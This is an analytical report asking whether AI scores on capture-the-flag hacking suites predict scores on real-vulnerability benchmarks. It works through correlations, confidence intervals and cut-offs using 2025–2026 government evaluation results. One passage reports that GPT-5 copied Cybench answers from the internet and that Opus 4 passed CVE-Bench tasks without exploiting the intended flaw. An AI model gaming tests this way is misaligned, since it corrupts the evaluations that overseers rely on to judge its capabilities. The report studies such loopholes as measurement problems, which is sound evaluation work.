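# Do AI scores on capture-the-flag suites predict scores on real-vulnerability benchmarks?

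## The two kinds of hacking test and how their agreement is measured

AI companies and government institutes test how well language models can break into computer systems. The tester puts a model in a sealed-off environment, gives it a command line and a target, and has a program check whether the attack worked. Most of these tests are one of two kinds. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) suite, the targets are puzzles from hacking competitions, and the model has to recover a hidden string called the flag. In a real-vulnerability benchmark, the targets are flaws that existed in real software, and the model has to reproduce, exploit or patch them. CTF suites are fairly easy to assemble because competitions publish their challenges, while a single real flaw can take up to three working days to set up. If both kinds of test rank models in the same order, testers can use CTF suites in place of real-vulnerability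 benchmarks.

### A planted flaw and an accidental one

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) describes a challenge named MOTP from the Hong Kong competition HKCert. The player receives a copy of a website's eight files and must get past its login page, which requires a username, a password and several one-time codes. The files reveal the username and password, and the program checks the one-time codes carelessly. A player who spots both flaws can log in and read the flag.

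One example of a real flaw comes from Lunary, a platform for AI developers that has paying customers. One version of its code let any user delete another user's project because it never checked whether that user had permission. The flaw was unintentional, and an outsider reported it through a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays for reports of flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later turned it into a test. One successful repair added a single condition to one line of code. (Andy Zhang is the first author of both papers.)

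A CTF author guarantees that a way in exists and usually shows the player only what is relevant. Real programs are large, and most of their code has nothing to do with the flaw. The average codebase in CyberGym, a real-vulnerability benchmark, has 1,117 files and roughly 390,000 lines, according to the blog post *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. The two kinds of test differ in where the flaw came from, but they overlap. Some Cybench puzzles involve publicly recorded flaws, and some benchmarks of real flaws hide a flag on the target to prove that an attack succeeded.

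Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Zhang and colleagues hold that well-chosen CTF challenges can be "effective proxies for real-world hacking". Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, object that competition authors design challenges for idealised settings that leave out much of the complexity of real software. Both could be right, because an unrealistic test can still predict scores on a realistic one. A vocabulary test, for example, may rank essay writers quite well. Finding out whether CTF scores predict scores on real-vulnerability benchmarks requires comparing the two sets of scores.

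### Five suites

Cybench's 40 tasks come from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does), forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. Zhang and colleagues measure difficulty by first solve time, the time the first human team in the competition needed, which runs from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This measure doesn't depend on the task author's opinion. Tasks that took humans longer were also harder for the models of 2024, none of which, without hints, solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. Times are harder to compare across competitions.

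Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, collected 40 flaws in web applications. Each is a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. The model can succeed in any of eight ways:

- take the site offline
- read files on the server
- create a file there
- change the database
- read a secret table in the database
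- log in as administrator
- raise an ordinary user's privileges
- make the server send a request to a forbidden address

In the zero-day setting, the model is told where the application is and what counts as success, but has to find the flaw itself. In the one-day setting, it also gets the flaw's public description. CVE-Bench scores should be reported with the benchmark's version number. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that modify themselves, version 2.0 fixed faults in the evaluation, and version 2.1.0 changed one success test from uploading a file to running code on the server.

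CyberGym is far larger, with 1,507 flaws in 188 projects. Wang and colleagues drew them from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them random inputs. All are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and most of the code is in C and C++. At Level 0 the model gets only the code. Level 1, the standard setting, adds a text description of the flaw. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and Level 3 adds the patch. To succeed, the model must produce an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one, which shows that it triggered the intended flaw. It does not have to take control of the program. A newer related benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), covers finding, triggering and patching for 920 flaws in 139 projects.

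BountyBench consists of 25 systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid between $10 and $30,485. Every flaw yields three tasks:

- **Detect.** The model gets the code with no hint and writes an exploit, meaning input or code that uses a flaw to do something the software should forbid. The grader accepts it if it works on the current version and fails once someone has repaired one of the known flaws, or if it breaks a standing check, for instance by taking the server down.
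- **Exploit.** The model knows the flaw and has to produce one particular outcome. In the Lunary case, it has to delete a named project while logged in as the wrong user.
- **Patch.** The model repairs the code. The reference exploit must then fail, and the software must still work.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how far models can get beyond crashing a program. It gives them a short description and the patch for each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs program code from websites, and grades 16 capabilities in five tiers. The model first has to reach the faulty lines, then trigger the flaw, then gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain attacks. The fourth tier is access to memory outside the sandbox, and the fifth is control of the program, up to arbitrary code execution (running any code the attacker chooses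 on the target).

| Suite | Target | Information given | Success test | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Competition puzzles in six categories | Task description, starter files | Correct flag | 40 tasks from 4 competitions |
| CVE-Bench | Web applications with critical flaws | Zero-day: address and attack goals. One-day: also the public description | Any one of eight attack goals | 40 CVEs |
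| CyberGym, Level 1 | Memory errors in open-source programs | Unpatched code, description of the flaw | Crash before the patch, none after it | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects |
| BountyBench | Open-source systems with bug bounties | Detect: code only. Exploit and Patch: also details of the flaw | Working exploit (Detect, Exploit) or working repair (Patch) | 25 systems, 40 bounties, 120 tasks |
| ExploitBench | Chrome's V8 engine | Description of the flaw, patch | 16 graded capabilities, up to arbitrary code execution | 41 flaws |

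Cybench and CyberGym differ in every column of the table. If they rank models differently, the cause could be the puzzle format, but it could just as easily be the cryptography tasks that only Cybench has, or the text description that CyberGym supplies. The four benchmarks of real flaws may also disagree with one another. Crashing a program from a description is a different job from taking over a hardened browser engine, so Cybench could plausibly agree with a benchmark of one and not the other.

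A single benchmark can produce more than one kind of score. Lee and Brumley count the flaws on which a model reached each tier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, instead reports the percentage of all available capabilities that a model demonstrated. Reaching and triggering the flaw account for 5 of the 16 capabilities. A model that triggered every flaw but got no further could therefore score about 31 percent on CAISI's measure and zero on arbitrary code execution.

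### A low CTF score as reassurance

Developers have used CTF results to argue that a model is safe to release. In February 2025, OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk of its model GPT-4.5 as low, based on more than 100 CTF challenges described in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model (OpenAI, 2025). With 12 attempts at each challenge, GPT-4.5 solved 53 percent of the high-school challenges, 16 percent of the college ones and 2 percent of the professional ones. OpenAI concluded that the model "does not sufficiently advance real-world vulnerability exploitation capabilities" to count as a medium risk. It added that the scores were probably lower bounds, since better tools and prompting could raise them, but it gave no similar caveat about using CTF challenges to judge how well a model can exploit real vulnerabilities.

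*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for arguing that a model is incapable of dangerous hacking. The template treats CTF suites as proxy tasks and requires the developer to give evidence that the proxies indicate real proficiency, which can come from expert opinion or baseline experiments.

A developer can also argue that a model is low risk by comparing it with other models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model solves 53 percent of Cybench, and xAI infers that it adds no substantial risk because it does not exceed the best existing models. OpenAI's argument depends on a low CTF score predicting low ability on real targets, while xAI's depends on models ranking in the same order on CTFs and real targets. Either assumption can fail without the other. Four months later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported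 results on CyberGym and CVE-Bench but not on Cybench.

### What else moves a score

A score measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory, a budget of tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) and a stopping rule. In the original Cybench experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied at 17.5 percent in one harness. When Zhang and colleagues gave both models a terminal session that stayed open between commands, Claude rose to 20 percent and GPT-4o fell to 10. In Lee and Brumley's standard runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained controlled memory access inside the sandbox on 16 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 13. When they added automatic reminders during the run, with the same models and flaws, Gemini's count fell to 8 and GPT-5.5's rose to 22. When two tests that used different harnesses disagree, the harness may be the reason.

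The stopping rule matters for the same reason. Lee and Brumley stop each run after 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one action. They argue that a spending limit would handicap models with higher prices per token, and that a time limit would handicap models running on slow servers that day.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 20 percent chance of solving each task. The first model leads by 50 percent to 20 percent on pass@1. It still scores 50 percent on pass@12, the measure OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, but the second model scores 1 − 0.8¹², or 93 percent. Comparing pass@12 on one test with pass@1 on another can therefore produce a disagreement that more attempts on the second test would have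 removed.

A test is saturated when models score so close to the attainable maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. That maximum can be below 100 percent because some suites contain broken tasks that nobody can solve. Scores can also bunch at the bottom. In ExploitBench's standard runs, all eight publicly available models scored zero when measured only by arbitrary code execution.

### Measuring agreement

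Suppose that five invented models take a CTF suite and a real-vulnerability benchmark.

| Model | CTF score (%) | Real-vulnerability score (%) | CTF rank | Real-vulnerability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 80 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 100 | 46 | 1 | 1 |

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the pairs of scores lie along a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). To get it, take each model's distance from the average on both tests, multiply the two distances, and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances:

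r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here the averages are 60 and 14, and r = 1,840 / √(4,000 × 1,320) = 0.80.

Spearman correlation, written ρ, is the usual rank correlation. It discards the scores and keeps the order. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models, and provided there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Only C and D have swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. ρ would be the same whether model E scored 12 or 90 on the real flaws, but r would change.

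### Few models, noisy scores, narrow spread

A correlation across only five models is very little evidence that two tests agree. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. For a correlation, its width depends mostly on the number of models. By the standard approximation, a Pearson correlation of 0.80 from five models has an interval from −0.28 to 0.99, which includes zero, meaning no correlation. With seven models the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.97, and with 30 from 0.62 to 0.90.

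Rank correlations can also be high by chance when there are few models. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 5 of those give a ρ of 0.90 or more, so two unrelated tests would agree that well one time in 24. They would rank three models identically one time in six. This calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it treats the models as independent draws, when several often come from the same company and share much of their training.

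Noise in the scores pulls their correlation towards zero, and scores on smaller suites are noisier. A model with an even chance of solving each task has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 8 percentage points on 40 tasks and 1.3 points on 1,507. CAISI gives standard errors of about 3 points for its CTF suite, which draws on 285 challenges, and about 1 point for ExploitBench. Published error bars can be too small. OpenAI, for example, notes that its usual method captures the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems but misses much of the variation between problems.

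How much chance lowers the measured correlation depends on each test's reliability, which is the share of the variance between models that reflects real differences rather than luck. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.90 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the expected correlation is 0.67. A modest correlation between two small test sets may therefore reflect a strong underlying relation. Researchers can use this formula to correct a particular result only if someone has measured the reliabilities.

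The same noise lowers the correlation more when the models are close in ability. With a standard error of 8 points, reliability is 0.86 if the models' true scores have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 20 points, but only 0.28 if that standard deviation is 5 points. Even without noise, selecting models of similar ability lowers the correlation, because small departures from the common trend are larger relative to the spread of scores. In the invented example, keeping only models B, C and D reduces ρ from 0.90 to 0.50 and r from 0.80 to 0.65.

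Saturation narrows the spread of scores in this way, and so does comparing only the newest models. Including old and weak models widens it. Almost any two tests of ability will rank a 2026 model above a 2023 one, so a table that includes both can show a high correlation that is of little use for ranking current models.

### Order and prediction

Two scores can have a high rank correlation even when one predicts the other poorly. For the five invented models, ρ is 0.90, and the best-fitting straight line predicts a real-vulnerability score of 0.46 times the CTF score, minus 13.6. The line predicts 23 percent for model D, which scored 8, and 32 percent for model E, which scored 46, the highest of the five. D and E have the best CTF scores, and both forecasts are off by about 15 points. For model A, the line predicts an impossible score below zero. A curve might fit better, but five points are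 too few to determine which curve, and a model that has reached 100 percent on the CTF suite can keep improving against real flaws while its CTF score stays the same.

Forecasts can also be accurate when the two rankings disagree. If five models all score between 60 and 64 percent on the CTF suite and between 30 and 33 percent on the real flaws, their order on one may be unrelated to their order on the other. A forecast of about 31 percent on the real flaws would still be within 2 points of each model's score.

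For a safety argument, the two ways a CTF score can mislead have different consequences. A model that does well on CTF puzzles but fails on real software causes a false alarm, while a model that does the reverse is wrongly judged safe. Pearson and Spearman correlations treat both errors alike, so anyone who wants to rely on a low CTF score has to check separately how low-scoring models did on real flaws.

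## Seven models on Cybench and CVE-Bench in US government tests of 2025

In December 2025, CAISI published scores for seven models on both Cybench and CVE-Bench. CAISI ran both suites on every model, so a disagreement between them is less likely to come from a difference in harness. The tests were meant to compare American models with Chinese ones, not to study whether the two suites agree, and they were part of a larger set that also covered programming, science and mathematics.

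Of the seven models, GPT-5 and gpt-oss come from OpenAI, Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1 come from DeepSeek, which is also Chinese. All except GPT-5 and Opus 4 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI tested six of the seven for a September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and added Kimi K2 Thinking after its release in November.

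### How CAISI ran the suites

CAISI uses its own non-public version of CVE-Bench, which combines some of the public tasks with some private ones, according to its November 2025 post about test logs. The charts in the post cover 15 tasks, while the public edition has 40. For Cybench, CAISI used the usual 40 tasks.

In both suites, the models get a copy of the target's source code, which they can study and attack locally before attacking the real target. On CVE-Bench, a scoring program keeps checking the target server for a particular effect, such as a new file or a loss of service. CAISI describes the task as developing an exploit for a known vulnerability but does not specify whether it used the zero-day or the one-day setting. The one-day setting gives models a public description of the vulnerability, which would probably raise every model's score, but not necessarily by the same amount.

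The number of attempts varied from model to model and can be roughly inferred from the scores. A model that tries 40 tasks once each can only score a multiple of 2.5 percent. GPT-5's Cybench score of 73.5 would fit 147 successes in 200 attempts, or five attempts per task. Opus 4's 46.9 would fit 75 successes in 160 attempts, and R1's 16.7 would fit 20 in 120. The CVE-Bench scores fit a set of 15 tasks, with gpt-oss's 42.2 equal to 19 successes in 45 attempts and Kimi K2 Thinking's 50.5 equal to 53 in 105. Other combinations would round to the same figures, but the scores look like averages over repeated attempts, which makes them estimates of pass@1. More attempts therefore make a model's score steadier but don't raise it.

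CAISI's later reports describe its harness and budget in more detail. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used the ReAct agent from Inspect, an open-source testing framework. This agent runs a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. CAISI limits each run by weighted tokens. According to its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, it counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23 percent and total input tokens at 2 percent. A run with 100,000 output tokens, 400,000 unique input tokens and 10 million total input tokens would use 100,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 392,000 weighted tokens. Total input can grow this large because an agent usually rereads its whole history at every step.

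The May 2026 report takes its definition of weighted tokens from the September 2025 evaluation, so CAISI was already counting tokens in a similar way when it tested these seven models. The budgets may have been different. In the 2026 report, they were 500,000 weighted tokens on a programming test and 1 million on a newer CTF suite.

### The scores and their correlation

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. Its last column is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that CAISI gave to the same models.

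| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 63.0 |
| Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The seven models form 21 pairs. In 17 pairs, the same model scored higher on both Cybench and CVE-Bench. One pair tied on Cybench, and the order reversed in the other three. Opus 4 scored lower than both OpenAI models on Cybench but higher than both on CVE-Bench, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored lower than gpt-oss on Cybench but higher on CVE-Bench.

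CAISI published the scores but no correlations. The calculations below were made for this report from the rounded scores in the table.

The average score is 43.16 on Cybench and 46.34 on CVE-Bench. The next table gives each model's distance from these averages and the product of the two distances.

| Model | Distance on Cybench | Distance on CVE-Bench | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.34 | 19.26 | 584.3 |
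| Opus 4 | 3.74 | 20.36 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss | 6.34 | −4.14 | −26.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −3.16 | 4.16 | −13.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −3.16 | −9.64 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | −7.66 | −10.34 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −26.46 | −19.64 | 519.7 |

The products add up to 1,250.4. The squared distances add up to 1,753.5 on Cybench and 1,405.5 on CVE-Bench, so

r = 1,250.4 / √(1,753.5 × 1,405.5) = 0.80

The standard method for a confidence interval converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which is 1.09 here. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.5 for seven models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for z of 0.11 to 2.07, which converts back to a 95 percent interval for r of 0.11 to 0.97. The interval barely excludes zero. It is also too narrow, because the method assumes the models are independent and three of the seven come from DeepSeek.

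The Spearman correlation is almost the same. Kimi K2 Thinking and V3.1 tie for fourth place on Cybench, so each gets a rank of 4.5. With ties, the safest method is to apply the Pearson formula to the ranks, which gives 22/√(27.5 × 28) = 0.79. Scores from two unrelated tests of seven models would correlate this strongly about one time in 40.

Much of the agreement comes from two models. GPT-5 has by far the highest Cybench score and R1 by far the lowest, and together they supply 88 percent of the sum of the products. Removing a single model can change the result a good deal:

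| Models included | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.80 |
| Without R1 | 0.68 |
| Without GPT-5 | 0.70 |
| Without R1 and GPT-5 | 0.51 |
| Without Opus 4 | 0.92 |

Without R1, the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from −0.29 to 0.96, which now includes zero. R1, released in January 2025, is the oldest of the seven models and the weakest on both suites. Among the five models between R1 and GPT-5, which all scored between 35 and 50 percent on Cybench and are harder to rank, the correlation is only 0.51.

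### Why Opus 4 and GPT-5 change places

GPT-5 leads Opus 4 by 27 points on Cybench, while Opus 4 leads by one point on CVE-Bench. This is the largest disagreement between the two benchmarks among the 21 pairs of models.

Part of this disagreement could be chance. CVE-Bench has 15 tasks, each worth 6.7 points, so Opus 4's lead there amounts to a sixth of a task. If each suite is a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks, the standard error is about 10.5 points for the 27-point gap on Cybench and about 17 for the one-point gap on CVE-Bench. The gaps favor different models, so they differ by 28 points, with a standard error of √(10.5² + 17.3²), or about 20. Chance alone would produce a disagreement at least this large about one time in six, and even more often for the most extreme of 21 pairs.

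This estimate probably overstates the role of chance. GPT-5 and Opus 4 faced the same tasks, so a suite that happened to contain many hard ones would have lowered both scores. Still, CVE-Bench's 15 tasks are too few to rule out that GPT-5 is well ahead of Opus 4 on flaws of this kind.

The rest of CAISI's table suggests another cause, which is that the models are good at different kinds of work. Opus 4 beats GPT-5 by nearly 4 points on SWE-bench Verified, which involves repairing real software. It trails by 25 points on OTIS-AIME, a set of 30 advanced school mathematics problems, by 10 on a second mathematics test and by 8 on graduate-level science questions. Opus 4 thus keeps up with GPT-5 on both tests that use real software but falls behind on problems written as self-contained challenges, as CTF puzzles are.

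Cybench's cryptography puzzles may matter here too, since they are often mainly mathematical problems, while the public edition of CVE-Bench contains only web applications. Comparing GPT-5 and Opus 4 on Cybench's web tasks alone would help test this explanation, but CAISI's table doesn't separate scores by category, so it remains a guess that fits the scores.

Loopholes may also have contributed to the disagreement. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had taken Cybench answers from the internet, and found that Opus 4 had passed some CVE-Bench tasks without using the intended flaw. Both would widen the disagreement, but the findings come from old logs, which may not be the runs behind the December table. The effect on Cybench would also be limited, since three tasks out of 40 are worth 7.5 points, just over a quarter of the gap.

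### A programming test did at least as well

SWE-bench Verified, which involves no attacks, consists of just under 500 problems that users or developers reported in 12 popular code libraries, including Django and matplotlib. The model gets the library's code and the original report, edits the code, and passes if the library's tests then succeed.

Even so, SWE-bench Verified matches CVE-Bench a little better than Cybench does. The sum of the products is 1,139.5 and the squared distances on SWE-bench Verified add up to 1,196.9, so

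r = 1,139.5 / √(1,196.9 × 1,405.5) = 0.88

The rank correlation is 0.89. Opus 4 ranks first, GPT-5 second and Kimi K2 Thinking third on both tests, and only two of the 21 pairs of models change order between them, both involving gpt-oss. The result also depends less on R1, since the Pearson correlation falls only to 0.85 without it.

Seven models are too few to conclude that a programming test is the better predictor. The 95 percent interval for SWE-bench Verified's correlation runs from 0.37 to 0.98, and nearly all of it lies inside the interval for Cybench. SWE-bench Verified also has nearly 500 tasks, which gives its scores a standard error of about 2 points, so noise lowers its correlations less than Cybench's. That advantage comes from the number of tasks, not their subject, so a CTF suite with 500 puzzles might have predicted just as well.

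Because a test without any hacking does this well, the 0.80 for Cybench may not show that CTF puzzles and real vulnerabilities call for the same hacking skills. More capable models may do better on nearly everything, in which case any two demanding tests would correlate, even if they had no skill in common. Cybench would then predict CVE-Bench only as a rough measure of general ability.

CAISI's other tests allow a partial check, because general ability should also show up in science and mathematics.

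| Test | Subject | Correlation with CVE-Bench | Correlation with Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Cybench | CTF puzzles | 0.80 | (same test) |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| MMMLU | Academic knowledge in many languages | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 0.52 | 0.78 |
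| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The three agent tests, in which the model uses tools over many steps, correlate with one another at 0.74 to 0.88. The knowledge and mathematics tests correlate with CVE-Bench at only 0.48 to 0.58. If general ability explained all of these correlations, they should differ less. The three agent tests may all depend on narrower skills, such as reading code, using a command line and recovering from mistakes during a long task.

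The seven models score close together on some of the knowledge tests (their MMLU-Pro scores all lie between 85.5 and 90.2), which lowers the correlations for those tests. Also, with only seven models, two tests that are equally good predictors could easily show correlations as different as 0.52 and 0.88.

The exception is OTIS-AIME. Its scores are well spread, from 58 to 92, and its correlation with Cybench is 0.78, almost as high as the correlation between Cybench and CVE-Bench. Its correlation with CVE-Bench is much lower. This fits the suggestion that Cybench rewards mathematical problem-solving in a way that CVE-Bench doesn't, though the correlation with Cybench again depends mostly on GPT-5 and R1, which have the highest and lowest scores on both Cybench and OTIS-AIME.

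A partial correlation makes the question about hacking skills more precise. It measures how closely two tests still agree once a third has explained what it can. With 0.80 for Cybench and CVE-Bench, 0.74 for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and 0.88 for CVE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, it is

(0.80 − 0.74 × 0.88) / √[(1 − 0.74²)(1 − 0.88²)] = 0.46

when the calculation uses unrounded correlations. Among models with equal programming scores, then, those that do better on Cybench also tend to do better on CVE-Bench. But the 95 percent interval runs from −0.56 to 0.93. Cybench may reveal a good deal about hacking that a programming test misses, or nothing at all, and it would take many more models to find out.

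### Predicting a CVE-Bench score

Daniel Kang, who developed CVE-Bench with Zhu and colleagues, argued in a May 2025 talk that CTF exercises poorly predict how AI handles actual vulnerabilities. A correlation of 0.80 supports only rough forecasts, so it does not necessarily contradict him.

The straight line that fits the seven models best is

CVE-Bench score = 15.6 + 0.713 × Cybench score

For a model that scores 40 on Cybench, the line gives 44. The seven models typically miss the line by about 10 points (more exactly, the residual standard deviation is 10.1). The margin for a new model must also allow for uncertainty about the line itself, which comes from only seven points. With 2.57 as the multiplier for a 95 percent interval at this sample size, the margin is

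2.57 × 10.1 × √[1 + 1/7 + (40 − 43.16)²/1,753.5] = 28

The model's CVE-Bench score could therefore lie anywhere from 16 to 72. The seven models in CAISI's table span a narrower range, from 26.7 to 66.7. A tester who knew only that a new model scored 40 on Cybench couldn't rule out that it was weaker than R1 or stronger than Opus 4 on real flaws. Two models in the table scored exactly 40 on Cybench, and their CVE-Bench scores differ by 14 points.

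Cybench scores aren't useless for this purpose, however. One way to measure their value is to remove each model in turn, fit the line to the other six and forecast the missing score:

| Method of forecasting CVE-Bench | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Average CVE-Bench score of the other six models | 14.6 |
| Line fitted to Cybench | 8.9 |
| Line fitted to SWE-bench Verified | 8.3 |

Knowing the Cybench score reduces the average prediction error by about two fifths, and knowing the SWE-bench Verified score reduces it slightly more. The Cybench line is furthest off for Opus 4, which scored 67 against a predicted 46. The SWE-bench Verified line is furthest off for DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 37 against a predicted 53.

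For a safety decision, the error for Opus 4 is the worse of the two, because the model would look average despite having the highest score in the table on real vulnerabilities.

### A cut-off at 50 percent

Suppose a developer considers a model weak at hacking if it scores below 50 on Cybench. Under that rule, all seven models except GPT-5 would count as weak. If a score above 50 on CVE-Bench marks a model as strong on real vulnerabilities, then GPT-5, Opus 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking are strong, though the last two would count as weak under the Cybench rule.

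Kimi K2 Thinking exceeds the CVE-Bench mark by only half a point, far less than one task is worth. If the mark were 60, two models would count as strong, and the Cybench rule would still miss Opus 4.

A lower cut-off on Cybench catches more of the strong models but also flags weaker ones. With the CVE-Bench mark back at 50, the trade-off is as follows:

| Model counts as weak if Cybench score is below | Strong models missed | Weaker models flagged |
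|---|---|---|
| 50 | Opus 4, Kimi K2 Thinking | None |
| 45 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss |
| 40 | None | gpt-oss, DeepSeek V3.1 |
| 35 | None | gpt-oss, DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek R1-0528 |

No cut-off on Cybench separates the two groups, because gpt-oss outscores Opus 4 there. A cut-off of 55 on SWE-bench Verified would have separated them, but Kimi K2 Thinking and V3.1 are only 1.4 points apart on that benchmark. A developer choosing the cut-off in advance could easily have misclassified one of them.

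Whether a model passes a fixed cut-off also depends on how many tokens the tester allows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that larger token budgets used to make little difference in hacking tests, because models soon got stuck. Since November 2025, the institute has found that the newest models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Under a tight limit, such a model could miss a cut-off that it would easily pass with more tokens, and an attacker wouldn't be bound by the tester's limit.

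The models in CAISI's table all date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. By July 2026, CAISI listed both Cybench and CVE-Bench as historical benchmarks. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise.

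The line from 2025 is even less informative for such models. For a model that solves all of Cybench, it predicts a CVE-Bench score of 87, with a 95 percent interval from 42 to 132. Scores above 100 are impossible, and a score of 42 would put the model level with gpt-oss.

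## CTF-Archive and ExploitBench in US and UK government tests of 2026

By July 2026, CAISI had switched to two harder tests. It used them to assess GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside three American models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The CTF suite, CTF-Archive Diamond, contains 285 difficult challenges from a hacking platform that Arizona State University developed. The real-vulnerability benchmark is ExploitBench, which CAISI rebuilt in Inspect and ran with Lee and Brumley's automatic reminders turned on. Models can use up to 1 million weighted tokens per challenge on the CTF suite and 300 messages per run on ExploitBench. A model that reasons at length therefore reaches its limit sooner on a CTF challenge, but not on ExploitBench, where every message counts the same regardless of length.

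The table gives each score in percent with its standard error. PortBench is a non-public programming test in which the model rewrites a command-line program in another language.

| Model | CTF-Archive Diamond | ExploitBench | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
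| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |

### GPT-5.5 against the two Claude models

GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by 4.9 points on the CTF suite but trails it by 16.5 points on ExploitBench. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On the CTF suite this is √(2.7² + 2.8²) = 3.9 points, so GPT-5.5's lead is about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. On ExploitBench the standard error of the gap is 1.6 points, so GPT-5.5's deficit is more than ten standard errors.

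Ten is too generous, though. CAISI's errors for the CTF suite fit the usual formula for a percentage, √[p(1 − p)/n], with n = 285, or one attempt at each challenge. Its errors for ExploitBench fit the same formula with n = 1,968, which is 41 flaws times 16 capabilities times three runs. If CAISI calculated them this way, it treated every capability as independent. But the capabilities build on one another, and a model that can't trigger a flaw can't use it to reach memory either.

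A more cautious estimate treats the 41 flaws as the sample. If a model's score varies from flaw to flaw with a standard deviation of 30 points (a guess, since CAISI doesn't publish the spread), each model's overall score has a standard error of 4.7 points and the gap between them has a standard error of 6.6 points. GPT-5.5's deficit is then 2.5 standard errors. The real figure is probably higher, because both models faced the same flaws and a hard one would have lowered both scores. Mythos Preview is very likely the better exploit developer, but the evidence is much weaker than ten standard errors suggests.

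The comparison with Opus 4.8 gives less support for forecasting from CTF scores. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 22 points on the CTF suite, more than five standard errors, but by less than 3 points on ExploitBench, which tests exploit development. CAISI's 2025 table shows the same pattern for GPT-5 and Opus 4. In both years, OpenAI's model did better relative to Anthropic's on CTF challenges than on real vulnerabilities. This could come from how the two companies train their models, but CAISI's scores can't confirm it.

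Correlations add little information with only four models. Only GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview swap places between the two rankings, so the Spearman correlation is 0.80, but two unrelated tests would agree at least that well one time in six. The Pearson correlation is 0.78, with a 95 percent interval from −0.72 to above 0.99.

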